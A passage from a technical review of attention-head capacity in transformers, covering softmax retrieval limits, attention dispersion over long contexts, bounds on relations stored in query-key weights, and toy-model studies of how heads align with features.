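Transformers divide their scores by the square root of the width $N$, which reduces the number of patterns they can retrieve. Lucibello and Mézard found that this number then grows like $e^{\lambda\sqrt{N}}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that multiplies the scores. With $N = 64$ and $\lambda = 1$ this is about 3,000, close to the 1,800 from the half-weight condition. Alemanno points out that a 64-dimensional head with 10,000 keys is near this scale. At a score of 8 and $\sigma = 1$, the match in such a head would get about 15 per cent of the attention. A trained head can raise the score by learning larger query and key weights.

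All these thresholds hold only for independent random patterns. Keys in a text often share features, so some overlap far more than random vectors would. Ghriss and Chakraborty also note that sharpening the softmax can't separate identical keys. In the pentagon, a key with both neighbouring features active is identical to one with the matching feature weakly active.

Ghriss and Chakraborty tested recall in small models with heads of width 64. The models were trained on up to 64 key-value pairs in 256 tokens and tested on up to 1,024 pairs in 4,096 tokens. Softmax attention kept perfect accuracy throughout, while two simple forms of linear attention failed soon after the number of pairs exceeded the head width. These results fit the predicted difference between linear and softmax attention, but 1,024 pairs are too few to test exponential growth. When the softmax model also rotated its queries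 and keys by position, which theories of random keys leave out, its accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent in the largest test.

Zhong and colleagues hypothesize that the exponential also explains why attention and feed-forward layers differ. Attention often has to find one particular token, so it benefits from precise matching. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, store facts from training and may gain capacity by letting unrelated facts share directions. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which Anthropic replaced the ReLU in feed-forward layers with a partly exponential function. The units became easier to interpret, but accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell.

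This work concerns items in the context. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* treats the number of relations a head can hold in its query and key weights as a separate limit.

### Why attention spreads out over long contexts

The $\ln n$ term has a consequence that does not depend on superposition. If a head's scores stay within a fixed range while the context grows, every weight eventually falls towards zero. Veličković and colleagues proved this with a short argument. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, then

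$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le A_{ij} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

They then showed that a transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded attention scores in every layer, because its continuous layers map a bounded set of inputs to a bounded set of outputs. Any head that attends to the whole context must therefore eventually disperse its attention as the context grows, however sharp it was on shorter texts.

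How soon this happens depends on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across heads in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model. A head with a spread of 5.7 could give at most about 7 per cent of its attention to any one token in that file. The largest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, and the theorem allows a head with that spread to attend sharply over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

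A head might avoid dispersion by multiplying its scores by a factor that grows with the context length $n$. Scalable Softmax (Nakanishi, 2025) uses $s \log n$, where $s$ is learned separately for each head. If a match outscores every distractor by $\Delta$, its weight becomes roughly $1/(1 + n^{1 - s\Delta})$, which no longer falls with length once $s\Delta$ exceeds 1.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved that $\log n$ is the critical growth rate for the attention scaling factor in a simplified model. Attention blends all tokens into a single direction if the factor grows more slowly, and each token attends only to itself if it grows faster. Other theories, based on Gaussian scores, give $\sqrt{\log n}$. The rates differ because the largest of $n$ Gaussian scores moves further from the rest as $n$ grows, whereas the simplified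 model keeps the gap between scores fixed.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explained these conflicting answers by counting close competitors. Let $N(t)$ be the number of positions with scores within $t$ of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical multiplier for the scores is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t > 0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

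In the pentagon example, 100 ordinary neighbours each score 4.15 below the match and together give $\Lambda = 1.11$. A single neighbour at triple strength scores 0.44 below the match and gives $\Lambda = 1.58$. One strong spurious score can therefore require more sharpening than a hundred weak ones. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) similarly links the critical sharpness to the keys closest to the query.

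Hayase and Karakida also found different growth rates for the multiplier in trained models. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text beyond its training length best when the multiplier grew roughly as $(\log n)^2$ or somewhat faster. A much smaller GPT model, trained with a separate adjustable multiplier for each context length, learned values that grew more like $\sqrt{\log n}$. Estimates of $\Lambda$ from the attention scores correctly predicted which model needed faster growth than $\log n$ and which needed slower. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that a uniform multiplier does not suit all heads, even within one model.

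### Dilution and lost matches in a trained model

An attention head may miss the right position in a long context because there are many distractors or because the right position's score has lost its lead over theirs. *SharpDraft* (2026) separates these effects in models that draft text for a larger model to check. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, 2026) found signs of both in a retrieval model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to name the document that answers a query, with 256 documents in its context, then tested it with up to 10,000.

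The model identified the right document for 95.8 per cent of queries from a standard search dataset when there were 500 documents to choose from, but for only 0.2 per cent when there were 10,000. In the layer where the model's answer begins to form, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of that output fell by only 36 per cent, so content from wrong documents had largely replaced content from the right one.

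Dilution was only part of the problem, because the heads also became less likely to score the right document highest as the number of documents grew. At 500 documents, at least one head in that layer gave the right document the highest score for 98 per cent of queries. This figure fell to 51 per cent at 2,500 documents and 8 per cent at 10,000. Sharper attention could help only when the right document still had the highest score.

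Scaling the scores by $\log n$ raised the success rate at 10,000 documents from 0.2 to about 17 per cent. The model was trained with this scaling, so the scores themselves may also have improved. Even with scaling, the right document received only about 2 per cent of the layer's attention. Adding a learned sink instead raised the success rate only to 2.5 per cent.

Gollapudi and colleagues' experiment shows how competing scores overwhelm a match, but they did not measure feature overlap, so we don't know how much of the competition came from cross terms. Many of their distractors were documents chosen for their similarity to the query, and genuinely similar documents can score highly without superposition. The test also went far beyond the training length.

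Another remedy is to remove low-scoring positions before computing the weights. In the same experiment, passing only the 256 highest-scoring documents to the later layers raised success to 18.8 per cent. *DashAttention* (2026) explains that a softmax over a fixed number of selected positions does not disperse as the context grows.

Entmax, a relative of the softmax, can give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero without fixing the number of such positions in advance. *EntmaxKV* (2026) compares the two functions in models that read only part of their stored context at each step. The entmax models retrieved perfectly over much longer texts and began to fail at around 200,000 tokens, about six times their training length. These methods can discard any number of weak spurious scores, but they still give weight to a strong one.

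### The cost of very sharp attention

The sharpest possible rule gives all attention to the item with the highest score. Veličković and colleagues explain why applying this rule to an already trained model can reduce accuracy. A head learns sharp attention by increasing its query and key weights, but this also makes overfitting more likely, which raises the chance that the wrong item gets the highest score. When that happens, a softer head would still copy something from the right item.

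Sharp attention also removes a benefit of averaging. Suppose four positions contain the same relevant feature, each mixed with different unwanted content of random sign. Averaging their values keeps the relevant feature at full strength and roughly halves the unwanted content. A head that attends to only one position copies that position's unwanted content at full strength.

Alemanno's model has the same trade-off, since each stored key is a noisy example of a hidden pattern and also serves as the value. At low sharpness, examples of other patterns swamp the output. At moderate sharpness, the head averages several examples of the right pattern and nearly recovers it. At high sharpness, the head returns the single closest example, including its noise. The moderate range widens with the square root of the head's width. On two sets of real images, however, accuracy was highest at a sharpness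 beyond the point where the softmax freezes, so averaging more examples is not always better.

When only one position holds the relevant feature, the head cannot reduce interference by averaging across positions. The attention weight scales that position's whole value vector, so any filtering has to happen elsewhere, for example in a gate on the head's output.

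## How many relations the query-key channel can hold

The capacities in the previous section concern keys that come from the input text. A head also has to store which features should attend to which, for instance that a certain first name should attend to a certain surname. It can store these relations only in its query and key weights, where each relation adds cross terms to the scores of the others. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Micah Adler works out how many such relations one attention layer can hold and how much dividing them among heads helps.

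### The task and the budget

Adler's task has $m$ items, such as the tokens of a vocabulary, and $m'$ one-way relations between them. The layer receives a context containing some of the items, one at each position. For every ordered pair in the context, it must determine whether the first item is related to the second. The relations are fixed, so one set of weights must store them and give the right answers in every context.

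In the simplest version, each item has exactly one target and is the target of exactly one other item, so $m' = m$. No query needs to attend to two positions at once, so any benefit from multiple heads here can't come from letting a token attend to several places, which is a common explanation for having them.

The total key dimension, $D_K = h\,d_{head}$, where $h$ is the number of heads, limits how many relations the query-key channel can hold. The query and key matrices together have $2\,d_{model}D_K$ parameters, and the computation needed for attention scores also grows with $D_K$. Dividing a fixed $D_K$ among more heads therefore adds no parameters and almost no computation.

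For most of the theory, Adler replaces the softmax with a simpler rule. The layer reports a relation if the highest score that any head gives to a pair exceeds a threshold. If the layer added the heads' scores instead, the heads would be equivalent to one head of width $D_K$, and dividing the budget among them would change nothing. Taking the maximum stops the errors of many heads from adding up. Adler cites a result by Zhong and colleagues that fits this reasoning. When they trained GPT-2 models of a fixed width with fewer heads, softmax attention got worse but a linear variant got better.

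### The smallest budget that could work

A counting argument gives a lower bound on $D_K$. A layer that can store any set of $m'$ relations needs at least one setting of its weights for each possible set, and there are $\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$ of these. If each weight holds a fixed number of useful bits, then

$$D_K \ge c\,\frac{m'}{d_{model}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}$$

for some constant $c$. The bound holds for softmax attention as well as for the maximum rule. Adler also proves it for weights of unlimited precision, provided that the weights are bounded in size and every score clears the threshold by a fixed margin.

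The bound is useful for estimating how the budget grows, but not how large it is. For 6,144 items with one relation each, a 768-dimensional residual stream and 8 useful bits per weight, it requires a $D_K$ of only about 7, whereas GPT-2 Small has a $D_K$ of 768 in each layer.

The number of arbitrary relations the query-key channel can hold grows only in proportion to its number of weights, because these relations aren't in the text and each one takes up bits in the weights. An associative memory's capacity grows exponentially with $d_{head}$, because the head only has to tell the keys apart and a space of $d_{head}$ dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal keys. The softmax can suppress noise in the scores, but it can't restore a relation that is missing from the weights.

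### Building the query and key matrices

Adler then constructs weights that come close to the lower bound. Suppose first that there is no superposition, so each item has its own dimension in the stream. The head can then give each item $j$ one of the random keys of $+1$ and $-1$ entries described earlier, called its signature $w_j$. The query of item $i$ is the signature of its target, $w_{\pi(i)}$, so a true pair again scores $d_{head}$, far above other pairs.

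With a threshold of $d_{head}/2$, the chance that a wrong pair passes falls exponentially as $d_{head}$ grows. So $d_{head}$ only has to grow like $\log m$ for all the roughly $m^2$ pairs to be classified correctly. By a standard tail bound, one head with a width of about 150 is enough for 1,000 items, with at most a 1 per cent chance of any error.

Now suppose that $m$ items share a stream of fewer dimensions, and that each item has a random vector $x_i$ of length one. The head can no longer read off exactly which item is present. It can take the dot product of $x_i$ with every item's vector, which gives 1 for item $i$ and about $\pm 1/\sqrt{d_{model}}$ for each of the others. Adler calls this approximate de-embedding. It needs no extra layer, because it can be built into the query and key matrices. If a head is responsible for a block $V$ of items, whose targets form the set $T$, its matrices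 are

$$W_Q = \sum_{s \in V} w_{\pi(s)}\, x_s^\top, \qquad W_K = \sum_{t \in T} w_t\, x_t^\top.$$

For an item $i$ in the block and an item $j$ among the targets, the query and key are then

$$q_i = w_{\pi(i)} + \sum_{s \ne i} (x_s^\top x_i)\, w_{\pi(s)}, \qquad k_j = w_j + \sum_{t \ne j} (x_t^\top x_j)\, w_t.$$

The query and the key each contain the correct signature plus a small leaked amount of every other signature in the block. Their dot product has four terms: the product of the two correct signatures, two products of a correct signature with leaked ones, and the product of the query's leaked signatures with the key's. The last term is the largest when the block is big.

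Its size follows from two steps. If the block has $B$ items, the leaked part of the query is a sum of about $B$ signatures, each multiplied by about $1/\sqrt{d_{model}}$, so its entries have size $\sqrt{B/d_{model}}$. The same is true of the key. Multiplying the two and adding up $d_{head}$ entries with random signs gives $(B/d_{model})\sqrt{d_{head}}$. A further factor of $\sqrt{\log m}$ covers the worst of all the pairs:

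$$\text{noise} \approx \frac{B}{d_{model}} \sqrt{d_{head} \log m}.$$

The signal is $d_{head}$. To keep the noise below a fixed fraction of the signal, $d_{head}$ must be at least proportional to $(B/d_{model})^2 \log m$.

### One wide head or many narrow ones

If one head handles every item, then $B = m$ and its width must grow like $(m/d_{model})^2 \log m$. Adler's construction instead uses $m/d_{model}$ heads with $d_{model}$ items each. Every head then needs a width proportional to only $\log m$, and the total is

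$$D_K \propto \frac{m \log m}{d_{model}},$$

which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The saving over one wide head is a factor of $m/d_{model}$, the degree of compression.

The table shows these requirements when there are eight times as many items as stream dimensions. Widths and budgets are in multiples of $\log m$, omitting constant factors.

| Heads | Items per head | Width of each head | Total budget |
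|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8\,d_{model}$ | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | $4\,d_{model}$ | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | $2\,d_{model}$ | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | $d_{model}$ | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | $d_{model}/2$ | 1 | 16 |

Halving the block size cuts the width each head needs to a quarter, so doubling the number of heads halves the total width. This saving stops at a block size of about $d_{model}$. Below that, leaked signatures are no longer the main problem, and each head still needs a width of order $\log m$ to keep the signatures apart.

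To handle items with several relations, Adler sorts the relations into batches in which no item appears twice as a source or twice as a target, and assigns each batch a head. The budget then grows with the number of relations $m'$ instead of the number of items. It stays close to the lower bound unless the relations are very dense or a few items have far more relations than the rest.

With a softmax in each head, the construction needs another factor of $\log m$. Attention divides scores by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, so the gap between a match's score and those of its distractors grows only like $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. This gap must exceed the logarithm of the context length, so a context of $\ell$ items requires $d_{head}$ of order $(\log \ell)^2$. The advantage over one wide head shrinks to $(m/d_{model})/\log m$. Each head with no match gives every position a weight of about $1/\ell$. Adler sums the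 attention weights of all heads, so the proof works only if the context is several times longer than the number of heads.

### A single head with a linear budget

The quadratic scaling of one wide head applies to heads that use de-embedding and random signatures. Adler points out that it is not a lower bound for every single-head design. The general lower bound is the same for one head as for many, and an earlier construction suggests that one head can do much better than quadratic.

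Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, considered a head that must count how many feature pairs from a given list are present in a query and key. They add together one rank-one matrix for each pair, as in the tensor-product rule, then reduce the sum to rank $d_{head}$ with a random projection. The key is a random projection of the stream vector, and only the query uses the list of pairs.

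Relative to a true match of 1, each stored pair that isn't present adds noise of about $1/\sqrt{d_{model}d_{head}}$. If $m'$ pairs add their noise with random signs, the total is

$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m'}{d_{model}\, d_{head}}}.$$

The head can therefore check up to about $d_{model} \times d_{head}$ pairs, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as no feature belongs to more than about $d_{head}$ of them. The post describes this as roughly one pair per parameter. For a head in GPT-2 Small, the product is 49,152.

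That figure assumes one active feature at each position. If five are active in the query and five in the key, the noise is five times larger. It then reaches a quarter of the signal at only about 120 pairs and equals the signal at about 2,000.

Solving for the width gives $d_{head} \propto m'/d_{model}$, which is linear, like Adler's lower bound. One head achieves this because leakage enters only through the query, so there are only as many unwanted terms as stored pairs. In Adler's design, the query and the key each contain about $B$ leaked signatures, which produce about $B^2$ unwanted products.

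The same reasoning lowers the earlier noise estimate of 0.6, which assumed overlaps typical of 64 dimensions in both the query and the key. If the query is looked up in the full 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the noise falls to about 0.18. This may partly explain why trained heads can attend so sharply.

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni give only a heuristic argument for generic pairs with random directions. Their rough calculations and experiments found that their constructions, including those for feed-forward layers, have high interference at widths of a few hundred. They expect trained networks to find similar algorithms with better constants.

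Any single head's scores depend only on $W_{QK}$, which has $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ entries, so making the head wider than the residual stream adds nothing. Even at width $d_{model}$, the noise in this construction is $\sqrt{m'}/d_{model}$. Each head has its own $W_{QK}$, and the maximum or the softmax keeps these matrices from merging into one. A layer that needs a total budget larger than $d_{model}$ must therefore divide it among heads, whatever design it uses.

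### What trained layers needed

Adler tested the theory by training query and key matrices on the task, with one target per item and fixed random item vectors. The experiments covered 64 to 512 items in total, streams of 16 to 64 dimensions and 1 to 64 heads, with ten runs for each setting. Each context had 16 items. A layer passed if its F1 score, which falls with both missed relations and false alarms, averaged at least 0.99.

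Performance rose sharply within a narrow range of $D_K$. The smallest budget that passed closely followed the predicted law:

$$D_K \approx 1.19\, \frac{m \log m}{d_{model}}, \qquad R^2 = 0.944.$$

Most of the deviation came from layers with only 16 stream dimensions, too few to satisfy the theory's assumption that $d_{model}$ is large compared with $\log m$. Without three of those points, the constant was 0.966 and $R^2$ rose to 0.992. In further runs with eight items per stream dimension, the required budget grew slowly as the number of items rose from 512 to 4,096, roughly in line with the $\log m$ factor. When Adler gave each of 128 items between 1 and 16 targets, the budget grew with the number of relations.

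The best number of heads also increased with compression, approximately as $1.65\,m/d_{model} - 6.64$, though with more scatter ($R^2 = 0.824$). At the smallest passing budgets, heads were 5 to 24 dimensions wide, with a median of 11, far narrower than the heads in language models.

A single head often failed at every budget tested, for example with 256 items in 32 dimensions and with 512 items in 64. Adler attributes this to interference from superposition, but the limit on a head's useful width probably contributes too. In the construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, the noise would be at least about 0.5 times the signal in the first case and 0.35 times in the second, however wide the head was.

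Three further experiments made the layer more realistic:

- **Softmax.** With a softmax in each head, several heads still did better than one whenever the items greatly outnumbered the stream dimensions. The layers needed larger budgets, in line with the extra logarithmic factor.
- **Copied values.** Adler then trained the layer to return a message belonging to the target item, using the raw scores as mixing weights. With 64 items in 16 dimensions, one head kept a high error at every budget while four or more heads brought it down. In 32 dimensions, one head was competitive, though four or eight reached the lowest error.
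- **GPT-2 embeddings.** The last test used a full transformer block and the fixed GPT-2 Small embeddings of 6,144 common tokens. Each of 16 positions contained the sum of two token embeddings. Given a query token, the block had to recall that token's target from its weights, find the position containing the target and name the other token there.

In the GPT-2 test, one position held all the information needed from the context, yet several heads did better than one at every total key width $D_K$ tested. Accuracy with several heads was nearly perfect at a $D_K$ of 512. With one head and a $D_K$ of 256 or more, some runs scored close to zero and the others levelled off at about 81 per cent. Very narrow heads also did badly, with eight heads of width 8 scoring lower than fewer, wider heads with the same total width.

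Interference alone may not explain the single head's failure here. Its width was still below the stream's 768 dimensions. With 6,144 relations and a width of 512, the noise is only about 0.18 of the signal by the single-head estimate, even with two tokens at each position. GPT-2's embeddings overlap less randomly than that estimate assumes, which could add interference. But some runs collapsed and others partly succeeded, which suggests that one wide head is also harder to train, as Adler notes.

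### Wide heads in language models

Tokui and colleagues observe that most families of open-weight models add heads as they grow and keep the width of each head fixed. Adler's theory offers an explanation. If larger models store more relations, extra heads are an efficient way to hold them.

Yet when Tokui and colleagues kept the total width fixed and used fewer, wider heads, their models became better at finding information in long texts. The two results need not conflict. Adler's main experiments measure how many relations fit into the weights, with only 16 items in the context. Tokui and colleagues tested far longer contexts, where telling the right position from its many distractors may matter more than storing relations. Their heads were also at least 128 wide, far above the widths that Adler found sufficient, so the benefit of narrower heads may not apply in that range. Neither paper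 varies the number of stored relations and the context length together, which would test whether context length explains the difference.

### When relations share a pattern

These limits apply to arbitrary lists of relations. A head can hold many more if the relations follow a pattern, because it can store the pattern once. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni describe two kinds of pattern.

When every feature in one group should match every feature in another, a single rank-one matrix can check all the pairs. With $d_{head}$ such pairs of groups, a head could check up to about $d_{model}^2$ feature pairs, or roughly 590,000 in GPT-2 Small.

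In the second case, the same linear map turns each query feature into the key feature it should match. If one rotation turned every country's feature into that of its capital, a head could match all the pairs by storing that rotation. The number of pairs could be exponential in the width. The simplest such map leaves every feature unchanged, so the head attends to positions that contain the same features as the query.

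A head might learn this matching rule by memorising individual features. Each feature it learns to match with itself adds a term $u_c u_c^\top$ to $W_{QK}$. With enough features in random directions, the sum approaches a multiple of the identity matrix; in the pentagon example, it was exactly such a multiple. The head can then match features it never learned. Counting stored pairs would therefore greatly overstate how much the head has to remember.

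Matching is even easier when features are mutually exclusive. A reader of the post pointed out in a comment that a head of width 2 could match any number of tokens with themselves if their queries and keys were points on a circle, precision were unlimited and the softmax were very sharp. According to the post's reply, this works because each position holds only one token, whereas several features active at once can produce a false match, as in the pentagon example. Adler's main model also has one item per position, so its interference comes from stored relations rather than from features that occur together.

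### What the OV circuit can do with the matches

A different objection, from another comment on the post, is that the OV circuit may limit a head before interference does. The OV circuit reads only the attended position, which *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes as half of the information. So if one key feature matches many query features, the head copies the same content for all of them, as in the "keep … at mind" error.

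A key feature passes the same content to every query feature that attends to it, which matters more when the key feature belongs to many relations. In Adler's basic task, each item is the target of only one other item, so the key alone identifies the relation and the OV circuit can give each relation its own output. In the construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, a key feature can belong to about $d_{head}$ pairs, so up to about 64 query features could attend to the same key feature in a GPT-2 Small head. The problem is greatest when whole groups of features match each other, which is also when the QK circuit can check the most pairs.

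Relations can share a head's output without harm if the head should copy the same thing for all of them. For example, a head that finds the subject of a sentence can copy the subject's features whichever word attends to it. If the output should depend on the query, the model can use separate heads with different OV circuits, or a later layer can combine the copied content with what is already in the residual stream at the query's position.

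Adler leaves the OV circuit out of the theory, arguing that it can't reliably correct attention to the wrong position. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni leave the OV circuit as an open problem, partly because a head often mixes values from several positions, so the result may contain many features at fractional strengths. Neither analysis shows which limit a trained head reaches first.

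## Single heads trained on known features

Lee et al. and Franco et al. studied how training arranges the features that a head reads, which cannot be inferred from the capacity limits on the query-key channel. Both groups trained single heads on features they had chosen, so that they could compare each head's weights with the right answer. They then looked for related structure in language models.

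### A task with two hidden variables

In the task of Lee and colleagues, a head has to find one of 16 positions and return the label stored there, which is one of ten. Each position also holds two hidden variables, which are lists of $r_1$ and $r_2$ numbers. A separate selector vector holds the same values of both variables as the target position, so the head can find the target by matching them:

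$$x_i = A_1 z_{1,i} + A_2 z_{2,i} + A_y e_i + \text{noise}, \qquad x_{sel} = B_1 z_{1,*} + B_2 z_{2,*} + \text{noise}.$$

$z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are the variables at position $i$, the asterisk marks the target, and $e_i$ encodes the label. The matrices are random and stay fixed during training. Because the selector and the positions use different matrices, the head has to learn which directions in the selector correspond to which directions in the positions.

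For the 8-wide heads, each variable had two to six components. Twelve components and ten labels need only 22 of the stream's 32 dimensions, so any crowding arises inside the head.

### Isolating one variable

Lee and colleagues' method, called contrastive covariance, measures how one variable affects the scores while the other stays the same. For each query $q$, they take two keys. In the first, $k^+$, the first variable has the same value $z_1$ as in the query. In the second, $k^-$, it has a different value $z_1'$. Both keys share a randomly chosen value of the second variable. The method averages the products of queries and keys over many samples and takes the difference:

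$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}] = W_Q B_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 (z_1 - z_1')^\top\big]\, A_1^\top W_K^\top.$$

The second variable drops out because it is the same in both keys and, in the query, it is unrelated to the first variable. The expectation on the right is a multiple of the identity matrix. $\Delta C$ therefore contains only the routes by which the first variable enters the query and the key.

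A singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into rank-one matrices. Each pairs a direction in query space with one in key space, and its singular value measures its strength. The query directions are orthogonal to one another, as are the key directions. Lee and colleagues count how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99 per cent of the sum of all the squared singular values. This count estimates how many components the variable has, and the directions show where the head represents them.

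The counts were right when both variables fitted within the head ($r_1 + r_2 \le d_{head}$). In one 16-wide head, the first variable had three components, each $+1$ or $-1$. Within the recovered directions, the queries and keys formed clusters at the eight corners of a cube, as expected.

To check that the head uses these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of the target's key and another position's key that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention to the other position, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. The comparison becomes less informative as $r_1 + r_2$ approaches the head width, because even a random swap then replaces almost the whole key.

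### When the variables do not fit

The score can also be expressed directly in terms of the hidden components. Leaving out noise and the usual scaling,

$$q^\top k_i = z_*^\top G\, z_i, \qquad G = B^\top W_Q^\top W_K A,$$

where $z_*$ and $z_i$ list the components of both variables, and $A$ and $B$ combine the matrices for the two variables. The entries of $G$ are virtual weights. Those on the diagonal match each component with itself, and the others produce cross terms.

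When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, $G$ was strongly diagonal, even within a single variable. When $r_1 + r_2$ exceeded $d_{head}$, off-diagonal entries linked the two variables, and contrastive covariance no longer recovered the right number of components. Since $G$ has rank at most $d_{head}$, a head with $d_{head} = 8$ cannot match 12 components separately, so it either leaves some out or mixes them.

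The heads with components of $+1$ and $-1$ still reached 99 per cent accuracy. Lee and colleagues say the softmax's "winner-takes-all" behaviour likely makes this compression possible, but they did not test that explanation, for instance by training heads without a softmax.

A rough calculation makes it plausible. Suppose that an 8-wide head spreads its capacity evenly over 12 such components. In suitable units, the target scores 8 on average, and the scores of other positions have a standard deviation of about 2.8. The noise is 0.35 of the signal, compared with 0.29 if all 12 components had their own channels. By the half-weight condition for the softmax, the target can keep half the attention weight against about 55 distractors with the overlap and about 400 without it. The task has only 15 distractors, so it may be too short for the overlap to cause many errors.

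With Gaussian components, accuracy fell to about 85 per cent in the 8-wide heads. Overlap may not be the only reason, because Gaussian vectors vary in length and a long key that partly matches the query can outscore the target. This is more likely when there are few components to match, as in many of the tests with narrow heads.

### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues then applied contrastive covariance to two open-weight chat models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. The results below are for Llama.

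They first studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. They wrote 2,000 prompts that listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles and then named one category. They chose the three heads that attended most selectively to that category's items, and compared the keys of items inside and outside the category. For each of five categories, $\Delta C$ had rank 1, so the category took up one direction in the queries and one in the keys.

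Swapping the keys' components along these five directions moved attention from items of the requested category to items of another category, and was much more effective than swapping components along five random directions. Some attention did not move, which suggests that the heads also used features the method had not found.

The second test used prompts that place nine objects in nine labelled boxes and end with a question about which box holds one of them. A head can find the right box by the object's position in the order ("the second pair") or by the object itself ("jam"). In nine heads that often attended to the right box, order usually took up two or three dimensions and object identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

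Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split it into a part due to order, a part due to object identity and a remainder. They show the split for one prompt, in which identity contributed more than order and some of the score remained unexplained, but they don't report the average unexplained share. The two features together occupy 11 to 13 of the head's 128 dimensions, which leaves most of them for other features.

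In the same example, order raised the score of one wrong box, and object identity raised the score of another. These errors might not be visible in the final attention weights. They could come from overlapping features, but they would also appear if the model represented the order of the boxes imprecisely.

Contrastive covariance requires the researcher to know which feature to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might remove that requirement, but one attempt to use them on queries and keys failed. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 features on a head that helps to pass on whether a subject is plural, then removed each feature in turn from the head's query. Removing the feature more than halved the effect under study for about 11.0 per cent of the features, but removing a random direction did the same for 11.6 per cent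 of the 1,024 directions tested.

### Training the features along with the head

The feature directions in Lee and colleagues' task never change, so only the head can adapt. Franco and colleagues trained the directions and the head together. They added an attention head to the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and had it compare the network's compressed vectors. The training loss has two parts:

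$$L = L_{recon} + \lambda L_{attn}.$$

The first part penalises reconstruction errors and therefore discourages harmful overlap between features. The second compares the head's attention weights with target weights, which come from applying a softmax to the target scores

$$s^{target}_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b T_{ab}\, f_{ia} f_{jb}.$$

This has the same form as the expansion of an attention score into feature pairs, so $T_{ab}$ is the virtual weight that the head should learn for the pair $(a, b)$. It is zero for every pair that the head should ignore.

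In the run with 20 features in ten dimensions, the features formed ten pairs of opposites when trained without the head. In that arrangement, a feature's opposite would lower the attention score by as much as the feature raised it. Training with the head prevented this interference by making the two features the head had to match orthogonal to the rest.

The head's weights also took a simple form. In the singular value decomposition

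$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, \phi_k \psi_k^\top,$$

Each singular value $\sigma_k$ has a direction $\phi_k$ on the query side and a direction $\psi_k$ on the key side. After training, only one singular value was large. Its $\phi_k$ pointed along the query feature and its $\psi_k$ along the key feature. Franco and colleagues call this match alignment.

A second run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, with target weights falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors and became orthogonal to the remaining 60, so the two groups no longer interfered with each other. If the 40 directions are independent, the other 60 features are crowded into only ten dimensions, or six features per dimension, compared with two overall.

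### Why singular vectors align with features

Franco and colleagues' first theorem concerns a head that should attend when feature $c$ is present in the query and feature $d$ in the key. The features stay fixed, and only the head learns. The best weights are

$$W_{QK}^{best} = \alpha\, \big(C_Q^{-1} u_c\big)\big(C_K^{-1} u_d\big)^\top, \qquad C_Q = \sum_a u_a u_a^\top,$$

where $C_Q$ sums over all features that can occur in a query, $C_K$ does the same for keys, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The matrix has rank 1, and its two singular vectors are the two features after a correction for how the whole set of features spreads through the space. If the features are spread equally in all directions, $C_Q$ and $C_K$ are multiples of the identity. The correction then changes nothing, and the singular vectors align exactly with $u_c$ and $u_d$.

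With more features than dimensions, there is generally no $W_{QK}$ that gives the chosen pair a virtual weight of 1 and every other pair exactly 0. The formula gives the matrix that comes closest by least squares. In the proof, Franco and colleagues generate the target attention from this matrix and show that training must recover it, so alignment is partly built into the theorem's target. The simulations are a stronger test because their targets give every other pair exactly zero.

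Interference can remain even when a head's singular vectors are aligned with features. The five directions of the pentagon are equally spread, so a head trained to match one of those features with itself would have exactly aligned singular vectors. For a query with that feature, a key with a neighbouring feature would still score 0.31 times as high as a key with the same feature. The cross terms disappear only if the other features are orthogonal to the ones the head reads.

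A further theorem links that orthogonality to the reconstruction penalty. It applies to two pairs of features, the first already aligned with the head's singular vectors, when overlap between the two key features is penalized. If some arrangement has no overlap and also gives the lowest possible attention error, training to the optimum removes any overlap.

The two processes alternated in a run with four pairs. The first singular vector reached its feature by about step 1,500 and the next by about step 4,000. A feature of the second pair then shifted abruptly, consistent with a move away from the first pair. Singular vectors also aligned with features across different numbers of features, context lengths and head widths, and in heads that rotate queries and keys by position. They failed to align when features were present less than about 4 per cent of the time, because the pairs became too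 rare for the head to learn.

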